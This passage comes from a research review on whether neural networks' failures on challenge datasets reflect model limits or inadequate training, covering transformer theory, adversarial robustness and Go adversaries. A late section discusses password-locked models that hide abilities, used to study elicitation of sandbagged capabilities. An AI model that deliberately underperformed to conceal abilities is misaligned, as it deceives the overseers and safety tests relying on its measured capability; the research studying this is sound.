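The other four, T ⇒ ¬T, T ⇒ εT, F ⇒ ¬F and F ⇒ εF, are for testing. A simple learner could keep a lookup table for each operator and fill it in from the four training sentences. Those sentences are enough to fill every table, because ¬ and ε each occur with both truth values and ⇒ occurs with all four combinations. Given T ⇒ ¬T, the learner looks up ¬T and gets F, then looks up T ⇒ F and gets F, which is correct. It gets the other three test sentences right in the same way. Geiger and colleagues call a training set fair for a task if this learner masters the task from it.

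Without the middle column of the table, a learner could adopt the rule that a sentence is false when it starts with T and contains ε. That rule fits all four training sentences but gets two of the four test sentences wrong. A fair test therefore has to give the learner the values of the parts as well as the value of the whole.

By this standard, the number-range test of Rozen and colleagues was unfair, because its inoculation examples didn't show how to order the numbers in the test. Geiger and colleagues show that two earlier tests of logical reasoning were similarly unfair, because the test designers had held out the only examples that showed how certain pairs of quantifiers interact.

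Geiger and colleagues then built a fair version of natural language inference. The sentences combine "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with negation and optional adjectives and adverbs. For instance, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". They replaced the ordinary vocabulary with made-up words, so a model had only the logic to learn. They used 500,000 of the more than 10²⁶ possible pairs for training, with labels for the phrases inside each pair. They confirmed that the table-filling learner reached a perfect score, then trained six neural networks. Guessing would score about 33%.

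| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| LSTM, one vector per sentence | 98.4 | 52.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| Tree-shaped network, one vector per sentence | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| Tree-shaped network on both sentences jointly | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| The same with a more flexible way of combining phrases | 99.9 | 90.3 |

Geiger and colleagues attribute the four low scores to the networks' architecture. The right method matches up the phrases of the two sentences and works out their relations, from the smallest phrases up to the whole sentences. Three of the four networks encode each sentence as a single vector before comparing them, and the fourth can compare words but can't repeat the comparison for larger phrases. Doubling the length of the vectors barely changed the results.

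The training scores suggest that the four networks did not all fail for the same reason. Averaging word vectors discards word order, a representation limit like the one in the proof. The LSTM with attention and the first tree-shaped network couldn't fit the training examples, so either they couldn't represent a suitable rule or training didn't find one. But the LSTM with one vector per sentence got 98.4% of the training examples right using the wrong rule.

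That last case shows a weakness in the definition. The table-filling learner knows the structure of the sentences in advance and assumes that an operator works the same way wherever it occurs. Data that allow only one option for this learner may allow many for a learner without those assumptions. Failure on a fair test therefore can't be blamed on missing information, but more redundant data might still have helped. When Geiger and colleagues added redundancy, the two joint networks quickly reached perfect scores, while three of the others did well only when the training data revealed so much that memorising them was enough. The network that averages word vectors never did well, because without word order it couldn't even memorise the training examples.

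### Rules that transformers can represent but struggle to learn

Geiger and colleagues didn't test a *transformer*, the design behind BERT and most current language models. A transformer turns each word or symbol into a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention updates the vector at each position using a weighted average of vectors from other positions.

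The best-known search limit in transformers concerns parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak had built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but found that ordinary training couldn't reach their solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation. It depends on *average sensitivity*, the number of bits in a string whose reversal would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n:

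as_n(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of bits of x whose reversal changes f(x))

For three bits, the average sensitivity is 3 for parity, 1.5 for a majority vote and 1 for a rule that repeats the first bit. For n bits, it is n for parity, grows roughly as √n for the majority vote and stays at 1 for the first-bit rule.

Transformers have difficulty with highly sensitive functions because attention takes averages. If a position averages over n symbols, changing one of them changes the result by only about 1/n, but in parity changing any symbol must reverse the answer. The model can magnify small differences through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread and so divides by a tiny number when the spread is tiny. But this also magnifies the effect of any small change to the model's parameters.

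Hahn and Rofin measure that effect as *sharpness*, the average squared change in the model's output after a tiny random change to its parameters. They prove that for a sufficiently wide model that answers +1 or −1, and for long enough inputs,

sharpness ≥ as_n(f)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially as the model gets wider)

For parity, as_n(f)/n is 1, so the sharpness of a wide model is close to 1 or higher. That is as large as the error of a model that answers 0 every time. A transformer that computes parity on long strings is therefore isolated, because nearly all slightly different settings of its parameters do badly. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and the error near such a solution provides little guidance towards it.

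Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority vote and first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the error dropped to zero. Transformers can evidently learn parity on short strings, but how often they do so is less clear, since Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed.

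They also found a limit that comes from transformers' bias toward less sensitive rules. They made random rules for labelling all 1,024 strings of ten bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the strings, and had it label the rest. The rule it learned was less sensitive on average than the true one, especially when it had seen fewer examples. This bias needn't be harmful, because many useful rules are not very sensitive.

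The proof covers only very long inputs and models whose positions can attend in both directions, as BERT's can. It also describes the solutions, not the path training takes, so it shows that training is likely to fail but doesn't prove that it will.

### Inputs longer than any in training

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM learn parity easily and apply it to longer strings than they trained on. Transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks but not on others. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to predict which tasks those are.

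Copying a string shows the difference. If no symbol occurs twice, the model can find the last symbol it wrote, look up what came after it in the original and write that. This works for strings of any length. If a symbol repeats, as in "dog cat dog cow", the lookup is ambiguous because both "cat" and "cow" come after "dog". The model then has to keep track of its position in the string, and a longer string may include positions that never appeared in its training data.

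Huang and colleagues express such methods in C-RASP, a small programming language. Its programs can count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. They can also use a position's close neighbours or its place in a repeating cycle, but no other information about position. Huang and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program exists for a task, an idealised learner trained on long enough inputs will apply the rule correctly to inputs twice as long. This learner fits the training data perfectly and chooses nearly the simplest transformer that does. Real training only approximates this.

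Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and testing them on inputs of 101 to 150. The transformers copied the longer strings well when no symbol was repeated, but badly when some symbols were. On a set of 17 simple formal languages, the transformers succeeded on the 13 for which the researchers had found a program and failed on the four for which they had proved that no program exists.

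One of those four languages looks trivial. Its strings contain the letters a, b and e, and the task is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b. LSTMs did well on all 17 languages, including this one. The transformers' failure is therefore hard to attribute to missing information, because the same kind of data was enough for another learner to generalise correctly. Comparing two architectures in this way is a practical alternative to the formal definition of fairness.

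Transformers can compute all four of these languages, so this failure isn't a representation limit of the kind shown in the word-order proof. On inputs of up to 50 symbols, many rules give the same answers as the right one but fail on longer inputs, and the transformer tends to learn one of those. Adding longer examples moves the failure to still longer inputs.

A newer question is how long the training inputs must be for a transformer to generalize to longer ones. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived the first estimates and concluded that more complex tasks need richer training data. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports growing evidence that model size and the number of examples often do not determine whether a transformer generalizes to longer inputs.

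### What written steps can change

All these results concern models that must answer immediately. Most current language models can first write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, which changes what they can compute.

The reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel. A longer input adds parallel computation but no layers, so one pass can perform only a bounded number of sequential steps. When the model writes a symbol and then reads it back, it gets another pass that can build on the last one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computational power these extra passes add for an input of length n.

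| Number of written steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with an amount of memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates a limited memory |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

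The positive results depend on a transformer being able to imitate one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each symbol it writes. They assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation. The claim that a single pass can't simulate every finite-state machine depends on a widely held but unproved conjecture about circuits. The results also show only what some transformer could do, not what training will produce.

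Written steps can also help when a transformer can represent a solution in one pass but training struggles to find it, as with parity. If the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Sensitivity then no longer grows with string length, and the right solution is no longer isolated. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits.

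In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which both kinds of limit appear. The model receives a list of n operations and must find their combined effect. The researchers compared three sets of 60 operations each. The first, Z₆₀, amounts to adding minutes on a clock. The second, A₅, consists of the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The third, A₄ × Z₅, pairs the same kind of rearrangements of four objects with addition on a five-hour clock.

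| Operations | Can one pass represent the rule at every length? | Accuracy without written steps, n = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Z₆₀ | Yes | About 1 |
| A₄ × Z₅ | Yes | About 1/4 |
| A₅ | No, assuming the conjecture about circuits | About 1/60, the same as guessing |

The transformers in the table had four layers. For A₄ × Z₅, they computed the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the operations, then guessed among the four remaining possibilities. A fixed-depth solution exists, but training didn't find it. On A₅, models that wrote the running result after every operation were always right at all lengths up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced those steps with filler, accuracy fell back to about 1/60.

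Even for A₅, the limit depends on depth and only matters for long enough inputs. Without written steps, models with two, four and eight layers tracked about 8, 30 and 110 operations. He and colleagues also found that models trained to write down only some of the running results, such as every second one, did no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the chain has to grow in step with the input. But this failure looks more like a search limit, because four layers can combine about 30 operations in one pass, so a model should easily be able to represent combining two between written steps.

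### Limits of the model or of the set-up

A critic of the third view can object that nearly every limit described so far disappears when someone changes the set-up. The word-order proof applies only to the basic model. Parikh and colleagues also tried a version in which each word's vector includes information from other words in its sentence, weighted by distance. In that version, "Ann" before "is" gets a different vector from "Ann" after "than", so the proof no longer applies. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that success on longer inputs depends strongly on how a transformer encodes position. Liu and colleagues called the failures on spelling errors and length mismatch "fundamental", but that could be true of two particular designs at most.

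The point is fair, so a claim about a limit should name the architecture, the input encoding and the output format. But the limits are still real. Someone who has to fix a given model by fine-tuning it can't change its architecture, so they can't remove the word-order limit. Removing a representation limit also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the rule. Parikh and colleagues' improved version scored only half a point higher on the photo-caption data, and it still got the example of the horses and the carriage wrong.

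Developers often choose a model's output format based on cost. He and colleagues discuss Jev, a model announced in September 2026 that answers in a single pass and is meant for jobs such as classifying text and screening requests. One pass is probably enough for most of that work, but no training could make such a model reliable on long inputs for a task like A₅. The same applies to systems that take a fixed number of hidden reasoning steps regardless of input length.

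### Limits in current models

Inputs much longer than those in training remain hard for current designs to handle reliably, even with careful tuning, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The paper avoids this problem on Sudoku puzzles by letting the model summarise its work as it goes, which keeps each stretch of reasoning about as long as those in training while the total length varies by orders of magnitude. Copying also seems to remain difficult, judging by *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), which argues that text is better viewed in two dimensions.

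Evidence about single-pass limits in full-sized models is harder to interpret. He and colleagues worded the A₅ task as a series of rotations of an object and gave it to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written steps, no model scored above 3% at any length from 4 to 16 operations. He and colleagues say this agrees with their theory. However, the models did just as badly on Z₆₀, which a single pass can solve, and even a two-layer transformer can easily handle four operations, so something other than depth must have caused these failures.

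They also removed the written steps from the models' work on school and competition mathematics. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the AIME 2024 competition. These models clearly rely on their written steps. It is unknown whether a single pass could ever solve the same problems, because nobody has worked out how much of the computation has to be done in sequence.

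When Qwen3-32B wrote out its steps, it solved 62% of the four-operation A₅ problems and 29% of the eight-operation ones. On longer problems, no model exceeded 7.5%. A representation limit cannot explain this, because writing down the running result after each operation solves the task at any length, and much smaller transformers learned to do that. The small models had trained on the task, whereas He and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models as released. The failure could therefore be an ordinary blind spot. Inoculating the models with worked examples would test this directly.

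## Whether a small dose that fails proves a limit

If someone inoculated the Qwen3 models with 100 worked examples of the A₅ task and the models' scores barely moved, the result would be Outcome 2 by the 2019 criteria. Liu and colleagues take that outcome as a sign of a "fundamental weakness" in the model. But it would show only that 100 examples of one kind, used in one training procedure, didn't help. We would have to rule out more ordinary explanations before concluding that the models can't learn the task.

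### Other reasons for a flat result

| Explanation | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a dose | The examples leave too many rules open | Train on ten or a hundred times as many |
| Too little variety | The model fits the examples with a rule too narrow for the test | Vary the examples and test again |
| Poor optimisation | Training stops too soon or takes steps of the wrong size | See whether the model gets its own inoculation examples right |
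| Too little pretraining | The model lacks the features that the examples build on | Give the same dose to a model with more pretraining |
| Unsuitable examples | The answers are wrong, or the model can't imitate them | Use better answers, or ones closer to the model's own style |

Poor optimisation could explain some of the flat results in 2019. The starting learning rate was probably fine, because Liu and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. But they halved the rate whenever the score on the original development set failed to improve, and stopped after five passes without improvement. If that score never improved, the fifth pass ran at a sixteenth of the starting rate, and all five together would have changed the model about as much as two passes at the full rate.

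The models recovered on word overlap under the same rule, so it allows enough training for an easy fix, but it may not allow enough for a skill that takes longer to learn. Accuracy on the inoculation examples would help show why a model fails, but Liu and colleagues report only test scores. A model that still gets those examples wrong either needs more training or can't fit them, while one that gets them right and fails the test has learned too narrow a pattern.

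### Plotting score against dose

A dose curve plots the challenge score against the number of inoculation examples. The doses are best spaced by a constant factor, as in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, because the bound for a finite list of rules showed that the dose a model needs can vary that widely.

If performance is still rising at the largest dose, the dose was too small. For instance, if Min and colleagues had stopped at 101 subject–object swaps, they might have concluded that BERT could learn only half of the skill, but 405 swaps were enough for it to learn the whole skill.

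When a curve rises and then levels off below the original score, as BERT's did on unseen number ranges, more examples of the same kind won't help much. Different examples may still work, so a plateau is as much evidence of a problem with the examples as of a limit in the model.

A curve that is flat from the start is the hardest to interpret, because it could turn upwards just beyond the last dose. Comparing models that share a design but differ in pretraining can help. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained several versions of RoBERTa with the same basic design, and those with more pretraining generally needed fewer examples. When more pretraining moves the whole curve to the left, the design can't be what held the weaker model back.

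Dose curves for a finished model don't separate the limits of its design from the effects of its earlier training. To separate them, researchers can train a network of the same design on the challenge examples alone, as Richardson and colleagues did with their logic and monotonicity fragments. If that network succeeds where an inoculated one fails on the same examples, the design is capable of the task, and the failure comes from the inoculated model's starting point or the training procedure. The networks trained on challenge examples alone scored below chance on the original inference task, but they can still serve as a control.

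### Why robustness can take far more data than accuracy

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, even in a very simple problem, a classifier can need many more examples to withstand slight adversarial changes to its inputs than to reach ordinary accuracy.

In their *Gaussian model*, each input x is a list of d numbers and each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An unknown list θ, of length √d, describes the typical member of the +1 class, and −θ describes the typical member of the other. Each input is

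x = yθ + σg

where g is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and the noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). For large d, then, any single number in the list is mostly noise.

The learner averages yᵢxᵢ over its n training examples to get a list of weights w, then labels a new input x by the sign of w · x. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The part of w · x that comes from θ has size θ · θ = d. The noise in w and the noise in x are independent, so the terms in their dot product mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of σ²√d. At the permitted noise level, this is a small fraction of d, so the sign is right at least 99% of the time.

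An adversary who can change every number in the new input by up to ε can shift w · x by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to about σ/√n, so while noise dominates the weights, the adversary can shift the result by about εdσ/√n. To keep this shift below d, n must be larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d at the highest noise level.

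| Goal | Enough for the averaging rule | Too few for any learner |
|---|---|---|
| 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs | 1 example | |
| 99% accuracy after changes of up to ε | A constant times ε²√d | A smaller constant times ε²√d / log d |

(The result for robustness applies to values of ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is again enough.)

The last column comes from a separate theorem that covers every possible learning algorithm when θ is drawn at random. With so few examples, the expected error under attack is at least ½(1 − 1/d), about the same as giving every input the same label. For a fixed ε, quadrupling the length of the input roughly doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, but ordinary accuracy still needs only one.

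Every learner fails at a low dose, however good its design, while simple averaging succeeds at a higher one, so failure at the low dose doesn't show whether a learner is well designed. The proof uses a single change for all the inputs of a class, which is closer to how a challenge set works, so the theorem isn't limited to adversaries who study a particular classifier. But Schmidt and colleagues count ordinary training examples, whereas inoculation uses altered ones, which may reveal the alteration and reduce the number needed. Their formula therefore can't predict the right dose for a real challenge set.

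The second model shows that the classifier's design can matter too. Each number in the input is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. As before, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs many more for robustness. A classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. Either more data or this extra step could therefore fix the linear classifier's failure at a given dose, so it would be arbitrary to blame only the amount of data or only the design.

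Schmidt and colleagues also trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It fitted the training images completely even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the dataset may be too small for robust training. But more data won't necessarily help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained against attacks fitted the hardest CIFAR-10 images only by memorising their labels, and that leaving those images out improved accuracy on attacked test images. These "hard" images are the ones that are slow to learn, including unusual and mislabelled pictures, so they aren't equivalent to a challenge set. They illustrate how the benefit of a larger dose can level off because of what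 the extra examples contain.

### A failure that vanished without inoculation

Some failures have gone away without any challenge examples. Breaking NLI, a challenge set by Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, consists of sentence pairs that require only simple knowledge of word meanings. Richardson and colleagues tested three models on it after training each on the photo-caption data.

| Model | Photo-caption test | Breaking NLI |
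|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 86.4 | 49.9 |
| ESIM | 88.5 | 68.7 |
| BERT | 90.7 | 94.3 |

The models are within 5 points of each other on the original test and 44 points apart on the challenge set. BERT did better on Breaking NLI than on the original test, so it has no performance gap to close.

All three models learned inference from the same training set, so the training set can't explain the difference between them. BERT differs from the others in design and pretraining, and we can't tell from the scores which of these caused the difference. Pretraining is the more likely cause, because the test depends on word knowledge that a model can pick up from ordinary text. The older models also started from pretrained word vectors, but such vectors tend to be similar for words that appear in similar contexts, even when their meanings are incompatible.

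The weaker models' failure showed at most a limit of those networks with that preparation, though in 2018 someone looking only at them might have taken it for a limit of neural networks on this task. But BERT had no comparable advantage on the six logic fragments, where it scored 46.1% before inoculation, against 44.3% for ESIM and 42.1% for decomposable attention. More pretraining fixed one weakness but barely changed the other, so researchers have to check separately for each skill whether a lack of pretraining explains the failure.

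### Irrelevant facts in maths problems

It is harder to tell whether the old failures persist in current models, because the recent HANS results described earlier don't cover the strongest systems. There is more evidence on distractions, especially irrelevant facts in maths problems.

*BanglaMATH* (2025) tests this by adding irrelevant facts to school problems in Bangla. Each fact contains one number and fits naturally into the story. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two best models in the study, lost more accuracy as the number of added facts grew. In the sample answers, the models changed their reasoning to use the irrelevant details.

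Lee and colleagues, whose noisy benchmarks appeared earlier, examined attention in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They gave it very simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added, such as one about the probability that a cat has a certain weight. The model paid much more attention to the added text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits with distraction causing the errors, but a model that was already confused might also return to the irrelevant text more often.

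Training against distractions carries over to some tests but not to others. In *Seirênes*, the model being trained also writes the misleading hints for its maths problems. The table shows how many points of accuracy Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost to distractions before and after this training.

| Test with distractions added | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| GSMIR (school maths) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
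| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |

Taken alone, the first row looks like Outcome 2, but it doesn't show that the model can't learn to ignore irrelevant facts in a story. The model had only 3 points to regain on that test, so even complete success would have made little difference. The training hints also differed from such facts, because they were half-true steps towards a wrong solution.

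In the same experiment, changing the examples got models past a plateau. Models trained on a fixed set of hints levelled off at a lower accuracy than models whose hints changed as they improved, even when the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash had written the fixed hints. These scores are for ordinary maths problems without distractions, so they measure how useful the hints were for training in general, not how well the models resisted distractions.

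Larger models also remain somewhat vulnerable. Distractions written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points in tests published in May 2026.

### Go programs that keep losing

The best evidence for a lasting weakness comes from the board game Go, where training used far more than a thousand examples. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search of possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

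Wang and other researchers had trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo does not detect in time. People can learn to defend against this *cyclic attack* quite easily.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences:

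- **Hand-written positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions based on the attack, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current adversary, trained a new adversary against the result, and did this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary.
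- **A different architecture.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which uses attention across the whole board. This program had no special training against the attack.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Results against earlier adversaries | Results against new adversaries |
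|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions | Never lost to the original one | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits to one, and 81% at 512 visits to another |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original one at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

All of these new adversaries used some form of the cyclic attack, varying the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These variations hardly matter to a human. A version of KataGo trained on hand-written positions also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an unrelated trick, in which it needlessly gave away two stones.

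More training protected the program against the attacks it had seen and made new ones harder to find. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But even nine rounds didn't produce a general defence against rings of stones.

The architecture test rules out convolution as the limit. KataGo's developer had proposed that convolution leads the network to judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The vision transformer doesn't use convolution but has the same weakness, though Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might not have it. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against an opponent with its own habits may never encounter a weakness they share.

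If so, the failure is a limit of the training method, and it is stronger evidence of such a limit than any flat curve that stops at 1,000 examples. It still isn't conclusive, because Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full defence. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences. The test is also stricter than in inoculation, where the challenge set stays the same after the model has trained. These adversaries trained against the finished program and searched for any remaining weakness.

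### Testing the method on abilities known to be there

None of these cases has a known right answer. To measure how often inoculation misses something a model can do, researchers need a model that is known to have an ability but doesn't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* because developers need to know whether a safety test might miss a dangerous ability.

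Researchers trained a language model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned this *password-locked* model on good answers to prompts without the password. The model's score with the password is the level that full recovery should reach.

On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution contains more information than a single choice and is harder to memorise.

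This matters for the 2019 experiment, because natural language inference is also a choice between a few options. A choice among three labels carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so 100 labels carry at most about 160. If a model can need several hundred such examples to reveal an ability it already has, a flat result at 100 is weak evidence that it lacks one. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of a limit after a flat result = odds before × P(flat if limited) / P(flat if learnable)

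Suppose a model with a real limit never improves after a small dose of data. If models also fail to improve half the time on skills they can learn, a failure at that dose only doubles the odds of a limit. If they fail to improve one time in twenty, it multiplies the odds by 20. Experiments with locked models can help estimate this failure rate for learnable skills, at least for those the model already has.

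The password-locked models also plateaued for reasons unrelated to missing ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained them on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, they did better than Llama-7B but stayed well below the level they could reach with the password, however many answers they trained on. The same happened when they trained on reference explanations of errors in code, probably because they couldn't imitate the explanations well. Scores recovered almost fully when the answers came from a model that performed the task in the same way as the unlocked one. Training for many passes over the data worked best, whereas the 2019 stopping rule tends to cut training short.

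A lock added by fine-tuning may be superficial and so unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small transformers that had to apply a series of simple functions to a list of numbers. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later. They still needed only a small number of demonstrations, but these were toy models, and an ability that a model hides for some other reason might be harder to bring out.

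Fine-tuning has remained effective in later work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as a strong method and the most widely adopted one. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested a different method on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their method shifts the model's internal representation along one direction, towards the value found in an honest reference. It recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

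Le and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed at the locked level until this change passed a threshold. They varied the size of the internal change, not the number of examples. But if fine-tuning has to cross a similar threshold, accuracy could stay flat as examples are added, even while the model moves closer to the threshold, and then jump.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that good results on a locked model may reflect only a weak lock, and that a model whose score stays low may have lost the ability during locking.

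### An experiment on the spelling failure

The spelling-error result from 2019 would be a good case to settle. Liu and colleagues blamed ESIM itself, but 1,000 misspelt examples may simply have been too few. Naik and colleagues' program can misspell as many MultiNLI training pairs as needed, and ESIM is small enough to train many times, so the following experiment should be affordable:

1. Inoculate the version of ESIM that has access to letters with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 misspelt pairs, using several random draws for each dose. Train one set of models with the 2019 stopping rule and another until they fit the inoculation examples.
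2. Train a fresh copy of the same network on MultiNLI with misspellings included from the start.
3. If the fresh copy learns to handle misspellings, train it further to fail on them unless a marker appears in the text. Then inoculate it without the marker, to measure how many examples it takes to restore an ability that is certainly there.
4. Train a network of a different design on the same data as the fresh copy.

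All the tests would use words that don't appear misspelt in the inoculation examples, so that a model couldn't pass by memorising particular errors.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The inoculated network recovers at 10,000 or 100,000 examples | The 2019 dose was too small |
| It recovers at 1,000 when training continues for longer | The 2019 stopping rule ended training too soon |
| It fits its examples but stays flat on the test, while the fresh copy succeeds | ESIM can learn the skill, but this kind of fine-tuning doesn't teach it |
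| The fresh copy fails, while the other design succeeds | ESIM has a limit, at least with this training method |
| Both the fresh copy and the other design fail | The data may be insufficient, so the next step is to try a model with more pretraining |

Only the fourth result would support the original conclusion about ESIM. The locked copy would show how much to trust a flat curve at each dose. If that copy needed 5,000 examples to recover an ability it already had, the flat curve up to 1,000 examples in the 2019 experiment would be almost no evidence of what ESIM can or can't learn.

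## Whether damage to the original task is contradiction or forgetting

When inoculation fails, the model's score on its original task stays the same. In the third outcome that Liu and colleagues described in 2019, that score falls, and they suggested that the two datasets contradict each other in some way. The cause may instead be catastrophic forgetting, in which training only on the new examples erases an old skill that was compatible with them. A better training procedure should be enough to prevent forgetting, but if the datasets conflict, someone has to decide which rule is right.

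### Forgetting without contradiction

A model with only two adjustable numbers can already forget. Suppose it scores a sentence pair by computing

score = w₁ × (1 if the words overlap) + w₂ × (1 if subject and object are swapped)

where a score of 1 means "entailment" and 0 means "not entailment". In the original set, the words always overlap, nothing is swapped and the right score is 1. The model gets this right with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The challenge examples have both overlap and a swap, and their right score is 0.

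The datasets don't conflict, because weights of 1 and −1 would get both kinds of pair right. But training on the challenge examples alone lowers both weights equally, because both contribute equally to the error, until they reach ½ and −½. The challenge examples then correctly score 0, but the original pairs score ½ instead of 1. Training on both kinds together would have reached 1 and −1.

Suppose the challenge set labelled overlapping pairs *without* a swap "not entailment". No weights could fit both datasets, so gentler training wouldn't help. The same conflict arises if the model can't represent swaps, because it then represents both kinds of pair identically. So whether two datasets contradict each other can depend on the model as well as the labels.

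Large networks can forget in the same way. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites a proof that forgetting can occur even when a single model could separate the classes in both tasks. According to *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), a model that sees only new data drifts away from its starting point, and mixing in old data counteracts this. If a fraction p of the training examples are old ones, training minimises

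(1 − p) × (error on new data) + p × (error on old data)

so the model can no longer give up the old skill at no cost.

### Telling them apart

The most direct test is to mix original examples into the challenge data. If the original score recovers and the challenge score holds, the damage was forgetting. If every gain on one dataset lowers accuracy on the other, whatever the proportions, the datasets probably conflict, at least for that model. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports that a moderate share of original data substantially improved results when models were retrained on adversarial examples. Min and colleagues likewise saw no loss on MultiNLI when they mixed subject–object swaps into the ordinary training data. The test is easy for inoculation, where the original training set is at hand. It is harder for current language models because their pretraining data are rarely available,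 as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes.

Researchers can also choose the training settings by the average of both scores, as Richardson and colleagues did in lossless inoculation. A single model that does well on both datasets rules out a contradiction. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that a contradiction exists, since the search may have missed it. Liu and colleagues instead chose the learning rate by the challenge score alone. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) notes that some later work does the same, and cites evidence that a lower learning rate can reduce the damage while giving comparable results on the new task.

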